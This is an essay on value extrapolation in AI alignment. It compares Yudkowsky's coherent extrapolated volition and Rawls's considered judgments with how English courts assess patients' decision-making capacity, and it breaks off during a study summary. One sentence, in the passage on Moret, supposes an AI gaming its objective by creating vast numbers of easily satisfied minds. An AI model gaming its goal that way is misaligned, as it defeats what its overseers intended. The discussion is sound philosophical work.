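# Decision-making capacity and which moments of a person's life count in value extrapolation

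## What value extrapolation takes from a person, and why the moment matters

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want without certain defects in their thinking, such as ignorance or haste. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on people's values, it has been suggested as a goal for very capable systems. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI do what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on, an idea usually called CEV. Extrapolation is appealing because people ask for things they would reject if they knew what they were getting, and a powerful machine that took every request literally could do great harm.

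An extrapolation has to start from a particular person at a particular time. Everyone begins as an infant, some people develop dementia, many have been drunk or terrified, and many change their minds about what matters. One limit of current methods, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is that it is unclear what alignment with even one person means when that person's preferences change or conflict across contexts.

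In Yudkowsky's introductory example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses wrongly that it is in box A, and asks for box A. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B can describe the problem in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. He will look back and wish that he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and box A was only his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. All four descriptions lead to box B, so the helper does not need to choose among them.

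They are not equivalent, though, because a later Fred looks back with regret, while a hypothetical present Fred makes the choice under full knowledge. This difference matters when more than a person's knowledge changes.

A man's family has owned an old sailing boat all his life. At eight, he wants the family to keep it for ever because he means to live on it. At forty, sober, he wants to sell it to pay for his daughter's schooling. At forty and drunk, at one in the morning, he wants to sail it out of the harbour at once. At eighty, he wants to give it to the village sailing club. If he learned at each of these moments that a storm was coming and that a buyer would pay £30,000, he would always choose not to sail into the storm, because he never wants to drown. He would still disagree with himself about the offer, because £30,000 is a great deal of money to him as a father, means nothing to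 him as a boy, and is no longer of use to him as an old man.

More correction may bring only some of these starting points together. The obvious correction for the drunk man is to remove the alcohol, which leaves the sober man of forty, so those two starting points merge. The boy is harder because he lacks experience as well as facts. Giving him experience means growing him up, which could go many ways, and the father who wants to sell is only one of the adults he might have become. Yudkowsky meets the same difficulty when he imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has to specify the code of an AI. If the extrapolation started with "the Fred of this passing moment", the education would take years, different courses of events would produce Freds who wrote different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. The man of eighty may have no defect to correct. He is calm, he knows what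 he knew at forty and more, and he wants something else.

### Rawls's considered judgments

The political philosopher John Rawls gave an influential account of which judgments a moral theory should start from. His subject was justice rather than an individual's wishes, but he too had to choose which judgments to build on. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he used one test for whose judgments count and another for when they count.

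Rawls's filter for people selects "competent moral judges", who have at least normal intelligence. Rawls did not require exceptional intelligence, because he thought ordinary people have moral insight too. A competent judge knows what an average person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case. He is reasonable, by which Rawls means that he follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to reconsider and tries to allow for his own biases. He understands human interests with sympathy, including those he can only imagine having.

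The test for occasions has more conditions. A judgment counts as considered only if the judge is safe from its consequences and does not stand to gain personally from it. It must concern a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind, and follow a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned could state their side. The judge must feel certain of it, and competent judges must have reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. The judgment must not come from consciously applying an ethical principle.

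Rawls gave a shorter version of all this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). He reduced the filter for people to a remark that each person "beyond a certain age", which he doesn't specify, and with the requisite intellectual capacity develops a sense of justice in normal social circumstances. He filtered occasions by excluding judgments that we make hesitantly or hold with little confidence, and those that we make when we are frightened, upset, or stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgments, which people make in conditions where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply.

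The preference for calm, informed judgments over panicky ones carries over easily to value extrapolation, but other requirements do not. Someone deciding whether to have an operation stands to gain or lose more than anybody else, so the rule against interested judgments, taken literally, would exclude nearly everything people decide about their own lives. The rule against hypothetical cases would exclude a healthy person's instructions about a future illness. The stability requirement has an awkward result for anyone whose views have changed. If competent judges decide one way one day and another way the next, Rawls counts neither decision as considered. By that standard, neither the views the man with the boat held at forty nor those he held at eighty would count, which leaves his family without an answer when they need one.

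### Whose judgments, and from when

Rawls's two filters correspond to two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whose judgments count at all. In value extrapolation, the people whose wishes go into the process are called the extrapolation base, and one can argue about whether it should include infants, for example. The second is which hours or years of a member's life the process should take its starting judgments from.

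A terrified professor passes Rawls's filter for people but fails his filter for occasions, while a calm eight-year-old may do the reverse. Someone may also be sure that a woman with advanced dementia belongs in the extrapolation base but not know whether to start from what she wants this afternoon or what she wanted at fifty.

Leaving out a person is more serious than leaving out a moment, because it removes every moment of that person's life. Rawls was aware of this danger. He defined competence by traits that help people come to know things and that people everywhere can have to some degree. He called it a mark of ideology to reserve competence for a race, a social class or an institutional group.

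### Leaving out, correcting, giving less weight

Rawls leaves out doubtful judgments. One can also correct a doubtful judgment, by asking what the person would have thought without the defect that makes it doubtful, or keep it unchanged and give it less weight. These three approaches can lead to different results.

Suppose the man with the boat has twice calmly told his solicitor that he wants to leave his sister £10,000. Then his sister has a serious accident, and that night he rings, frantic, to raise the amount to £40,000. He dies before anyone can ask him again, and his executor is free to follow his wishes as best she can. If she leaves out the call, she pays £10,000, the amount he gave in both calm statements. If she corrects the call for his panic, she pays her best estimate of what he would have said a week later, calm but knowing that his sister could no longer work, say £25,000.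 If she gives the call half the weight of a calm statement, she pays the weighted average, (10,000 + 10,000 + ½ × 40,000) ÷ 2½, which is £16,000.

Each treatment has a weakness. Leaving the call out also discards his knowledge of the accident, the only relevant thing he learned that night. This method is worse for people whose judgments are all doubtful, because it leaves nothing of theirs. Averaging produces a sum that he never named in any state of mind. Correction requires someone to decide what counts as a defect, and it looks best here only because everyone would agree that the panic was one and his concern for his sister was not.

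Yudkowsky draws this distinction using the person's own aspirations. In a harsher example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Suppose we could look into Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky is much warier of ordinary people extrapolating one another's wishes. He writes that a friend should stop extrapolating where the other person would no longer readily agree, because our guesses are unreliable and we have a strong urge to meddle in other lives "for their own good". He allows that society recognises exceptions, such as parents and children.

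Giving less weight has a standard mathematical form in machine learning. Tan and colleagues describe a model with the name Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes a choice $c$ rises with the expected utility of that choice:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. If two options differ by one unit of utility and an observer starts with no idea which one the person prefers, seeing a single choice should make the observer about 95 per cent sure when $\beta$ is 3, but only about 62 per cent sure when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is zero the observer learns nothing from the choice, so leaving a judgment out is the limiting case of giving it less weight.

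However, a lower weight does not correct an error. The model treats error as noise, but Tan and colleagues object that real people depart from their best choice in systematic ways. The man's panic pushed his figure up, and a lower weight reduces that effect without removing it.

### The circularity problem

Behaviour alone, however much of it we observe, cannot show which part of a choice is defect and which part is value. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that, without some normative assumptions, nobody can learn from a person's behaviour both what they prefer and how rational they are. Tan and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the same behaviour fits the hypothesis that the person is working against their own preferences.

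More data alone would not settle which assumptions to use. In many fields, we can check a person's judgment against an independent standard, such as using a tape measure to test their estimates of distance. Idealizing subjectivism, a well-known view in metaethics, rules out such a check for values. It holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after a suitable process of idealization. On this view, we can't call a process suitable because it gets the right answer, since the process itself determines which answer is right. This leaves open what does make a process suitable.

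Full information helps correct factual mistakes, but a person's conclusions can still depend on the order in which they learn the facts. A persuasive book may lead a reader to different conclusions at twenty than at sixty. The facts also do not settle a conflict between two things the person cares about. If we let the person choose which process to trust, the choice may depend on when we ask. A man may trust his sober judgment when sober, but insist when drunk that he only knows what he really wants after a few drinks. If we ask instead what he would choose once idealized, we must already have picked an idealization. Checking that the idealized person approves of the process does not help much either, because a process that turned him into a fanatic would probably also make him approve of it.

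Many fields define a person's idealized preferences as those they would have with rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues argue that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences, which not everyone has to share. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. This is a fair challenge to any rule that discards what people think when they are upset. But consistency is weak evidence that a preference should count, since phobias are also consistent.

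Rawls guarded against one form of the circle. He refused to define competent judges by the conclusions they reach, and he excluded judgments that come from applying a principle, because a principle can't be tested against its own products. He still had to justify his choice of the judges' traits, and he did so on the ground that experience connects those traits with coming to know something. This is a good defence if there is something to know. In *A Theory of Justice*, his goal is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after weighing rival conceptions of justice and either revising their judgments to fit one of them or keeping their original judgments. Rawls grants that there may be no unique equilibrium and that the judgments we start with may affect where we end up, but he thought it useless to speculate about these matters.

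But the choice of starting moment affects only part of the result. No version of the man with the boat wants to drown. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is. The choice needs defending only when plausible starting moments lead to different results, as with the sale of the boat, because whoever picks the moment then partly determines the result.

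### Why medicine is a useful precedent

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill came close to describing the whole problem. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says an officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing as one wishes and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If the harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn him and then let him go. His exceptions cover one kind of person, children, and some kinds of moment, when someone is delirious or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

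Mill does not say there whose view should guide the officer's next step. Doctors and courts have had to answer that question, because somebody must accept or refuse treatment for patients who are confused, unconscious or very young. Four terms from medicine and law recur in the cases that follow. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, which doctors and courts assess through narrower abilities such as understanding the relevant information. Substituted judgment means deciding for someone as that person would have decided if able. Best interests means deciding for someone by what is best for them, and their wishes may be one factor. An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives while they have capacity, to apply after they lose it.

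These tools work much like the treatments of a doubtful judgment. A finding of incapacity takes away a patient's power to decide the matter, though their wishes may still count for something. Substituted judgment is a form of correction, in which the decision-maker imagines the patient without the illness and works out what they would say. A best-interests decision can give a confused wish some weight without making it decisive. An advance directive leaves the decision to the patient's earlier self.

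Medicine is a useful precedent because its decisions involve real patients and deadlines, and because courts that rule on them give reasons. We can look up which person and which moment a court gave authority to, and on what grounds. The comparison is limited because capacity applies to one decision at one time, while an extrapolation of everything a person values would need a starting point for all of it. A patient may, for example, be unable to decide about an operation but able to choose lunch.

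## Coherent extrapolated volition on infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease

In Yudkowsky's plan for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI models the minds of everyone alive when it begins work, in as much detail as it needs, and estimates what they would want under better conditions. Those people include six-month-old babies and people with severe brain damage or advanced Alzheimer's disease.

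### Four improvements and three measures

Four clauses describe the better conditions. The first is that we knew more, so Fred gets the box with the diamond. The second is that we thought faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. He imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but, after another week's thought, would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. The third is that we were more the people we wished we were, which rules out Fred's plan to kill Steve. The fourth is that we had grown up farther together. The AI also models how people would influence one another as they matured, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

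The extrapolation happens in a model, so nobody's actual brain changes. The AI might give the modelled mind new knowledge, have it think for a year, or see what its opinions would be after fifty years of growing up. When the AI looks for agreement between people, it considers how strong and clear their wishes are rather than taking a majority vote, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent.

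Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to judge how far to trust a result. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a result at a short distance. You would need a long education before a result at a medium distance looked obvious, and a result at a long distance would make no sense to you.

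The AI should do less as these measures grow, and it should give up on positive action sooner than on prevention. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. These rules are provisional, since he wrote later in the same text that they might belong to the world people eventually choose rather than to the AI's initial program.

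The measures suit adults like Fred better than babies. Almost any wish an adult could have is a long distance from a six-month-old baby, because she couldn't understand any explanation of it. Taken literally, the cheesecake rule would let her future self forbid things but hardly ever ask for anything. Her own extrapolated wishes could give the AI a reason to stop someone from poisoning her, but it would need other people's wishes as a reason to teach her to read.

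### Why Yudkowsky extrapolates humanity together

Yudkowsky argues against having the AI give each person whatever that person's own extrapolation asks for. One of his reasons is that infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might not ask to be "rescued", as most of us would understand the word. Extrapolated individually, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want it. An AI that took individualism too literally might make a baby vastly more intelligent without the baby ever becoming a grown human being. He points out that the idea that babies should grow into people comes from their genes and their parents, and is not in the mind of a six-month-old.

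Whether he is right depends on the method of extrapolation. If the AI only adds facts and speed to a baby's mind, the result may well be a highly intelligent baby who still wants little except milk, warmth and company. If the AI models fifty years of growing up in a family, the result is a fifty-year-old woman who is almost certainly glad that somebody brought her up. But the second method assumes the rescue from the start, because it includes parents who raise the baby. We include them because we think parents should do that, and nothing in the baby's mind selected this course over the other.

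With adults, CEV can use the person's own view of who they would like to be, such as Fred's hope to stop hating people. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to use only the desires that the person would want it to use. A baby has no view about who she would like to be or which of her desires should count, so somebody else has to supply one.

Under CEV, the AI extrapolates the volitions of the whole population and looks for a joint answer, so what adults want for babies counts as well as what the babies' extrapolated selves would want. Yudkowsky suggests that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside the range to grow into it. A 6-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding how to develop further. He offers this as one thing people might decide. He does not defend the age of 18, and evidence about adolescents' judgment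 might change it.

His main argument for starting with a joint extrapolation of everyone is that people could undo it. It could lead to each person getting their own wish after all, or even to infants being left to go their own way, as he imagines might happen in the civilisation of the thirty-second century. An AI that started with separate wishes could not switch to a joint extrapolation, because no single person's wish could change the rules for everybody.

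This is a good reason for a programmer in doubt, but it protects a minority less than it seems to, because the joint answer changes only if the joint extrapolation supports the change. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. Babies are probably safer than most minorities, because adults already decide for them and usually love them.

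The argument also fits babies better than the other people he names. A baby has yet to grow up, but a woman of eighty with Alzheimer's disease did so decades ago. Requiring that she grow into an acceptable state of mind does not settle whether the AI should restore the person she was at sixty, halt the disease where it is, or just keep her comfortable. Someone with severe brain damage from birth has no earlier self to restore, and substituted judgment has the same problem with people who never had capacity. Yudkowsky works out his argument for infants and leaves these cases open.

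### Why babies are in the extrapolation base

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a website that explains AI alignment, defines the extrapolation base as all living humans and argues against making it narrower or broader.

"Coherent extrapolated volition" gives three main reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, if people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, their extrapolations can give animals one, whereas including animals at the start could lock in a mistake. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things. Third, animals do not sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead or get angry with people who try to take over the world. The dead are less alien than animals, and some of them contributed to the project, but like animals they cannot protest. The extrapolation can include them later if a large majority of the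 living would want that.

A baby cannot protest or sponsor anything, so the argument from political support would seem to exclude her as well. Arbital gives four reasons for including very young children, along with tribes who have never heard of AI and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) who turn out to be retrievable:

- Ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead people.
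- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

None of these reasons depends on what a child can understand, remember or decide, so they apply equally to a man in the last stage of dementia. Unlike Rawls's competent judges, a baby does not have to pass any test to be included in CEV's base.

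The appeal to not being a jerk is the weaker reason, because it relies on a feeling about who has been wronged, and that feeling depends on custom. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that leaving out animals is unfair in the same way, and that people in the past would plausibly have felt no discomfort about leaving out many powerless humans. So the feeling supports including babies, but it cannot show that only humans should be included.

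Presence in the future is a stronger reason to include someone, at least for babies, who will live with the results longest. It is weaker for a man of ninety-five with dementia, unless the AI can cure him. It applies fully to a child born next year, but a base limited to people alive today would exclude that child. Moret would keep updating the base, so that at every time t the AI serves the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings who exist at t. Moret rejects the simpler rule of serving whoever would exist after the AI had acted, because the AI could then make its task easy by creating vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes.

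Avoiding offence to relatives is a way to keep the peace with people who have some power. It gives no reason to include an abandoned baby or an old woman who has outlived her family, and the relatives of the dead might take offence too.

The argument from simplicity relies on a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. A reader commenting below the Arbital article doubts that there is one here and lists several rivals, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. The article's own boundary is less simple than it looks, since cryonics patients are legally dead. Moret adds that simplicity does not make a proposal morally better, because extrapolating one person would be simpler.

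A better reason to include these people is that the AI's actions will affect them. Moret appeals to a principle from democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented. This principle covers a baby and a man with dementia directly, whether or not they have anyone to speak for them. It also covers animals, so anyone who wants to include only humans needs a further argument.

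Capacity could still matter later in the process. Arbital discusses a fallback in case most people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be brutally selfish. If the result went against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project, the AI would try again, leaving out any extrapolated decision process that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power to. This rule is aimed at selfish adults, but it might also exclude a baby if the AI had extrapolated her by increasing her intelligence without giving her an upbringing.

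### Which moment the extrapolation starts from

By default, CEV starts from people's present minds, even if they are asleep, drunk or delirious. Yudkowsky writes that a passing whim "does count for something" in a person's extrapolation. But if a later self would predictably be horrified by the whim, the later self's view may outweigh it, even though that view is more distant.

This works well for the drunk man with the boat. His regret the next morning is easy to predict, and he would understand it if someone could get him to listen. It works less well for dementia, because a woman whose disease is getting worse may have no later self who could look back with regret. If any version of her would be horrified by her present wishes, it is probably her earlier self. CEV could still extrapolate what she would want if she knew more and thought better, but that again raises the question of which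 mind to restore.

Yudkowsky asks whether a society's past should have a veto over its future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he expects our future to horrify us because things will get better. The analogy doesn't support favoring the later self in dementia, because the change there is a loss of abilities.

Another approach to learning human values fixes in advance the time t at which a person's values are assessed. The AI looks for small comparisons in the person's thinking at or around t, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor or not wanting to walk down a certain alley. It weights these comparisons by their strength and combines them into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Nobody has more than a few such comparisons in mind at once, so the AI also estimates how the person would answer short hypothetical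 questions. The questions have to be short because a long series of them could create new preferences. Wishes about one's own wishes, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weight of the other preferences.

The procedure takes the time t as given and includes no method for choosing the best one. Averaging over a period can reduce the effect of moods, but a short period gives passing urges more influence, and a long one leaves more time for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them. What the person wants later can count only as evidence of what they wanted at t. The AI corrects the person's factual mistakes but does not make a cruel utility function kinder. Later moral growth is an unsolved problem for this approach. Many people regard such growth as part of who they are, and a stable utility function leaves little room for it unless the designers deliberately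 allow values to change within limits.

This gives the person at t much more authority than CEV does, and it requires less guessing about distant future selves. But it only works for someone who already has preferences about the matter. If a man is drunk, the designers can set t to the following afternoon, but for a baby they would have to wait years, and most of the short questions have no answer until then.

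Christiano (2012) took a third route in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's goal through a process that would arrive at good values, instead of listing the values. As the online essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises Christiano's rule, a mathematical model of one human brain spends centuries in a specified environment reflecting on what is good, and the AI's utility function is whatever that brain comes up with. The definition is fairly precise, even though nobody could compute the result exactly.

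Under this rule, the starting moment is the state of the brain when someone models it. The designers could choose a healthy, rested adult, so they would never have to extrapolate the values of a baby or a person with dementia. How those people fared would then depend on how much the chosen adult cared about them. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

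### One baby, many possible adults

If CEV relies on a baby's future growth, it needs a way to choose which growth to use, because different upbringings would produce different adults and nothing in the baby's mind makes one of those adults the real result of extrapolating her. Fred the hunter-gatherer had the same problem, but he at least begins with a language, a moral outlook and hopes about what he will become.

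Suppose Ella is six months old and lives in north Wales, and her parents have not decided whether to bring her up speaking Welsh or only English. The AI models 1,000 ways her childhood might go. In nearly all of them, the adult Ella is glad that somebody fed her and protected her from disease, so for decisions about feeding and protecting her it hardly matters which adult she becomes.

The choice of language is harder. Suppose her parents choose Welsh in 600 of the childhoods, and 95 per cent of those Ellas are glad of it. In the other 400 she speaks only English, and one in eight wishes her parents had chosen Welsh. Altogether, 620 of the 1,000 adults favour a Welsh upbringing. If her parents were less keen and chose Welsh in only 200 of the childhoods, the same rates would give a total of 290. The majority has reversed although nothing about Ella has changed. The AI has mostly measured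 her parents' inclinations, because people tend to approve of the upbringing they had.

Spread helps by showing that the answer is uncertain. Where the future is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. This is sensible for Ella's religion or career, which she can choose when she is older. It is less useful for her first language, because her parents have to speak to her in the meantime and she cannot become a native speaker at eighteen.

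Low spread would not solve the problem either, because spread measures how well the AI can predict the adult, not whether the adult has the right to speak for the child. If Ella's parents were certain to choose Welsh, the AI could predict her adult view with 95 per cent confidence, but the baby would be no more in favour of Welsh than before. A childhood in a closed sect that reliably produced contented members would also have low spread.

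Applying CEV to children is also circular, because the AI is supposed to choose its actions by predicting what they would want as adults, but those actions would change how they grow up. Yudkowsky recognised that CEV's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future CEV had to predict, and wrote that he was still working out how to prevent an infinite recursion.

Adults arguably have the same problem to a lesser degree. Moret makes the related point, in defence of animals, that ordinary humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their own extrapolated wishes. This is a good reason not to exclude Ella from the base, but her extrapolation is still indeterminate. An adult's is less so, because existing commitments rule out many futures and the adult can say which kinds of change would count as improvement.

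A more promising defence is that CEV does not need an exact answer for each person. Yudkowsky describes it as extrapolating a population, in which individual uncertainties may matter less. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree on something, without knowing which individuals would. That could establish that humanity wants its babies fed and protected from disease. The choice between Welsh and English would still depend on what Ella's parents want, since Ella does not yet want either.

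## How courts and hospitals test capacity: a prisoner-patient who refused amputation

A prisoner-patient known in the English law reports as C refused an amputation to treat his foot. He had a severe mental illness and might die without the operation, so it was unclear whether doctors should follow his refusal. The High Court decided his case, *Re C*, in October 1993, and English law still tests decision-making capacity in much the same way as the court did then.

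C was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had been serving a seven-year prison sentence for stabbing a woman he used to live with when doctors diagnosed him with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. By 1993 he had long stopped being violent and lived on an open ward, but he still had some delusions. He believed that he was a great doctor, according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*, and a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University mentions his belief that he had an international medical practice.

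That September he developed gangrene in one foot. A vascular surgeon expected him to die very soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chance of surviving without amputation at 15 per cent at most. C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". The surgeon booked the operation in the hope that he would change his mind. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, reports that the Broadmoor authorities apparently thought for a while that surgeons could operate without C's consent if two of them agreed he was unable to decide. Then a solicitor visited C, and the surgeon said he would never operate on a patient who refused. C accepted antibiotics and a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue. He improved, and the immediate danger passed.

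The gangrene could return, so C's solicitor asked the hospital to promise not to amputate in future. The hospital refused, and C applied for an injunction. Mr Justice Thorpe heard the case at C's bedside.

C's own psychiatrist, who had known him for years, thought him incapable of deciding. Thorpe rejected her evidence, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He also thought her fear of C's imminent death had influenced her view. An outside forensic psychiatrist thought the illness had reduced C's capacity without destroying it. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that he blamed his doctors for the state of his foot. The surgeon didn't find the refusal unusual, because many of his patients had refused to lose a limb. He pointed out that amputation itself carried a 15 per cent risk of death.

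According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages, in which the patient takes in and retains the information about treatment, believes it, and weighs it to reach a choice. Thorpe applied the law's presumption that every adult can decide, and found that the evidence about C had not displaced it. He barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent. The order also covered any other hospital C might move to, according to the headnote in 4PB's *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)*.

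C later moved to a psychiatric hostel, where he lived quietly with both legs until he died of a cause other than gangrene. Whether he survived refusing the amputation could not prove whether he had capacity in 1993.

Thorpe gave authority to the wishes C had that October, while ill with schizophrenia. He did not try to work out what C would have wanted if he had never been ill, which an extrapolation of C's wishes might attempt first. He also let C's 1993 refusal bind C's future doctors, and some commentators took the order as support for advance directives.

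### The four abilities, applied to C

Most theorists agree that capacity requires at least four abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists as choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Choice is the ability to communicate a decision, which a stroke can take away from someone whose mind is otherwise working. C could communicate his decision, and he gave everyone the same answer.

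Understanding means grasping the relevant facts. C could take in and remember what his doctors told him about the gangrene and the operation. Even the outside psychiatrist, who had doubts about other things, accepted this.

Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to oneself. The encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with dementia and gangrenous feet who can repeat her surgeons' warning, but then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She understands the warning but does not appreciate it. But disbelief alone does not show that a patient lacks appreciation. A Christian Scientist may reject a doctor's prognosis because he trusts in prayer, and assessors have to distinguish him from someone who has lost touch with reality.

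C's case was weakest on belief. The outside psychiatrist said C did not really believe he might soon die, but the psychiatrist could not tell whether illness, ordinary conviction or both explained this. Thorpe was more generous and found that C believed the information "in his own way". That wording glosses over a good deal of doubt, and another judge could have decided the case differently on the same evidence.

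A later case shows more clearly how a patient can fail the capacity test. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020), a public observers' account of a hearing, describes a Mr Smith with severe paranoid schizophrenia and a blackened foot. Smith believed that his former neighbour was causing the damage with a gadget, so he saw no medical reason to amputate. His delusion directly concerned the decision he had to make. C's psychiatrist feared something similar, because some of C's delusions concerned health, life and death, but Thorpe was not persuaded that they had produced the refusal.

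Reasoning means using the facts to compare the options according to what one cares about. The surgeon first estimated that C had about an 85 per cent chance of surviving an amputation and at most a 15 per cent chance without one, so keeping his foot lowered his chance of survival by some 70 percentage points. Few people would make that choice, but it follows from his stated preference. He also accepted treatments that spared his foot, which suggests that he had weighed this operation rather than rejecting doctors altogether.

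C may have had two grounds for refusing. He predicted that the gangrene would not kill him, and he also told the surgeon that he would rather die than lose a foot. Better information about gangrene could correct the prediction but not the preference. If he meant what he told the surgeon, he would still refuse in an extrapolation that gave him perfect medical knowledge.

### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

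Courts refined Thorpe's approach over the next decade, and Parliament then put the law on capacity in England and Wales into the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Act presumes that a person has capacity, so anyone who thinks that the person cannot decide must prove it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, such as using plainer words, an interpreter or a quieter room.

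Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. The Court of Protection, the specialist court that hears cases under the Act, considered another man's refusal to have a foot amputated in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015). The judge explained that a capable adult may refuse treatment whatever the consequences and does not have to justify the decision to anyone.

A person lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to make the decision when they need to make it. They are unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Failing at any one of these is enough. The list omits Thorpe's second stage, belief. Some researchers read it into the word "use", arguing that people do not use information they don't accept, but there is no consensus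 that the Act's criteria and the four abilities are equivalent.

The Act's test applies to one decision at one time, so a woman who is too confused to decide in the morning may be able to by noon, when a drug has worn off. The older practice was to declare people competent or incompetent for all decisions, sometimes using general tests such as counting backwards from 100 in sevens.

The order in which assessors apply the parts of the test also matters. 39 Essex Chambers (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, reports an appeal about a person called CT. A barrister argued that the first judge had confused the two parts of the test by treating insight into one's own mental impairment as part of the information CT needed to understand. The barrister said assessors should first examine the ability to decide, without considering the impairment, as a safeguard for people with mental impairments.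 This is persuasive, because otherwise a patient who disputes her diagnosis has already failed part of the test. It does not satisfy those disability-rights critics who object to capacity tests altogether.

To protect unwise decisions, an assessor must judge how a person decides, not what they decide. The philosophers and clinicians Culver and Gert thought this went too far. In one of their cases, a severely depressed patient refuses electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) out of terror, although it has helped her before and no other treatment has worked. Her reasoning is consistent, since she now fears the treatment more than death. Culver and Gert would still find her incompetent, because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this standard could also find a dialysis patient incompetent if she decides, after years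 of treatment, that she would rather die than continue. But looking only at the process has a drawback too. It leaves the decision entirely to the patient's present, frightened self and gives no weight to her earlier self, who knew from experience that ECT had helped.

Someone who fails the capacity test loses the final say, and others then decide in their best interests. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) reports on LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and dry gangrene in her fingers and toes. She opposed surgery and asked for a delay, but the court authorised the amputation.

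### How often mental illness impairs the abilities

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested American hospital patients: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a person from the community of the same sex and race and of similar age, education and occupation, who had never been treated in hospital for mental illness or heart trouble. Most of the patients took the tests within days of admission, often before medication could have done much to relieve psychiatric symptoms.

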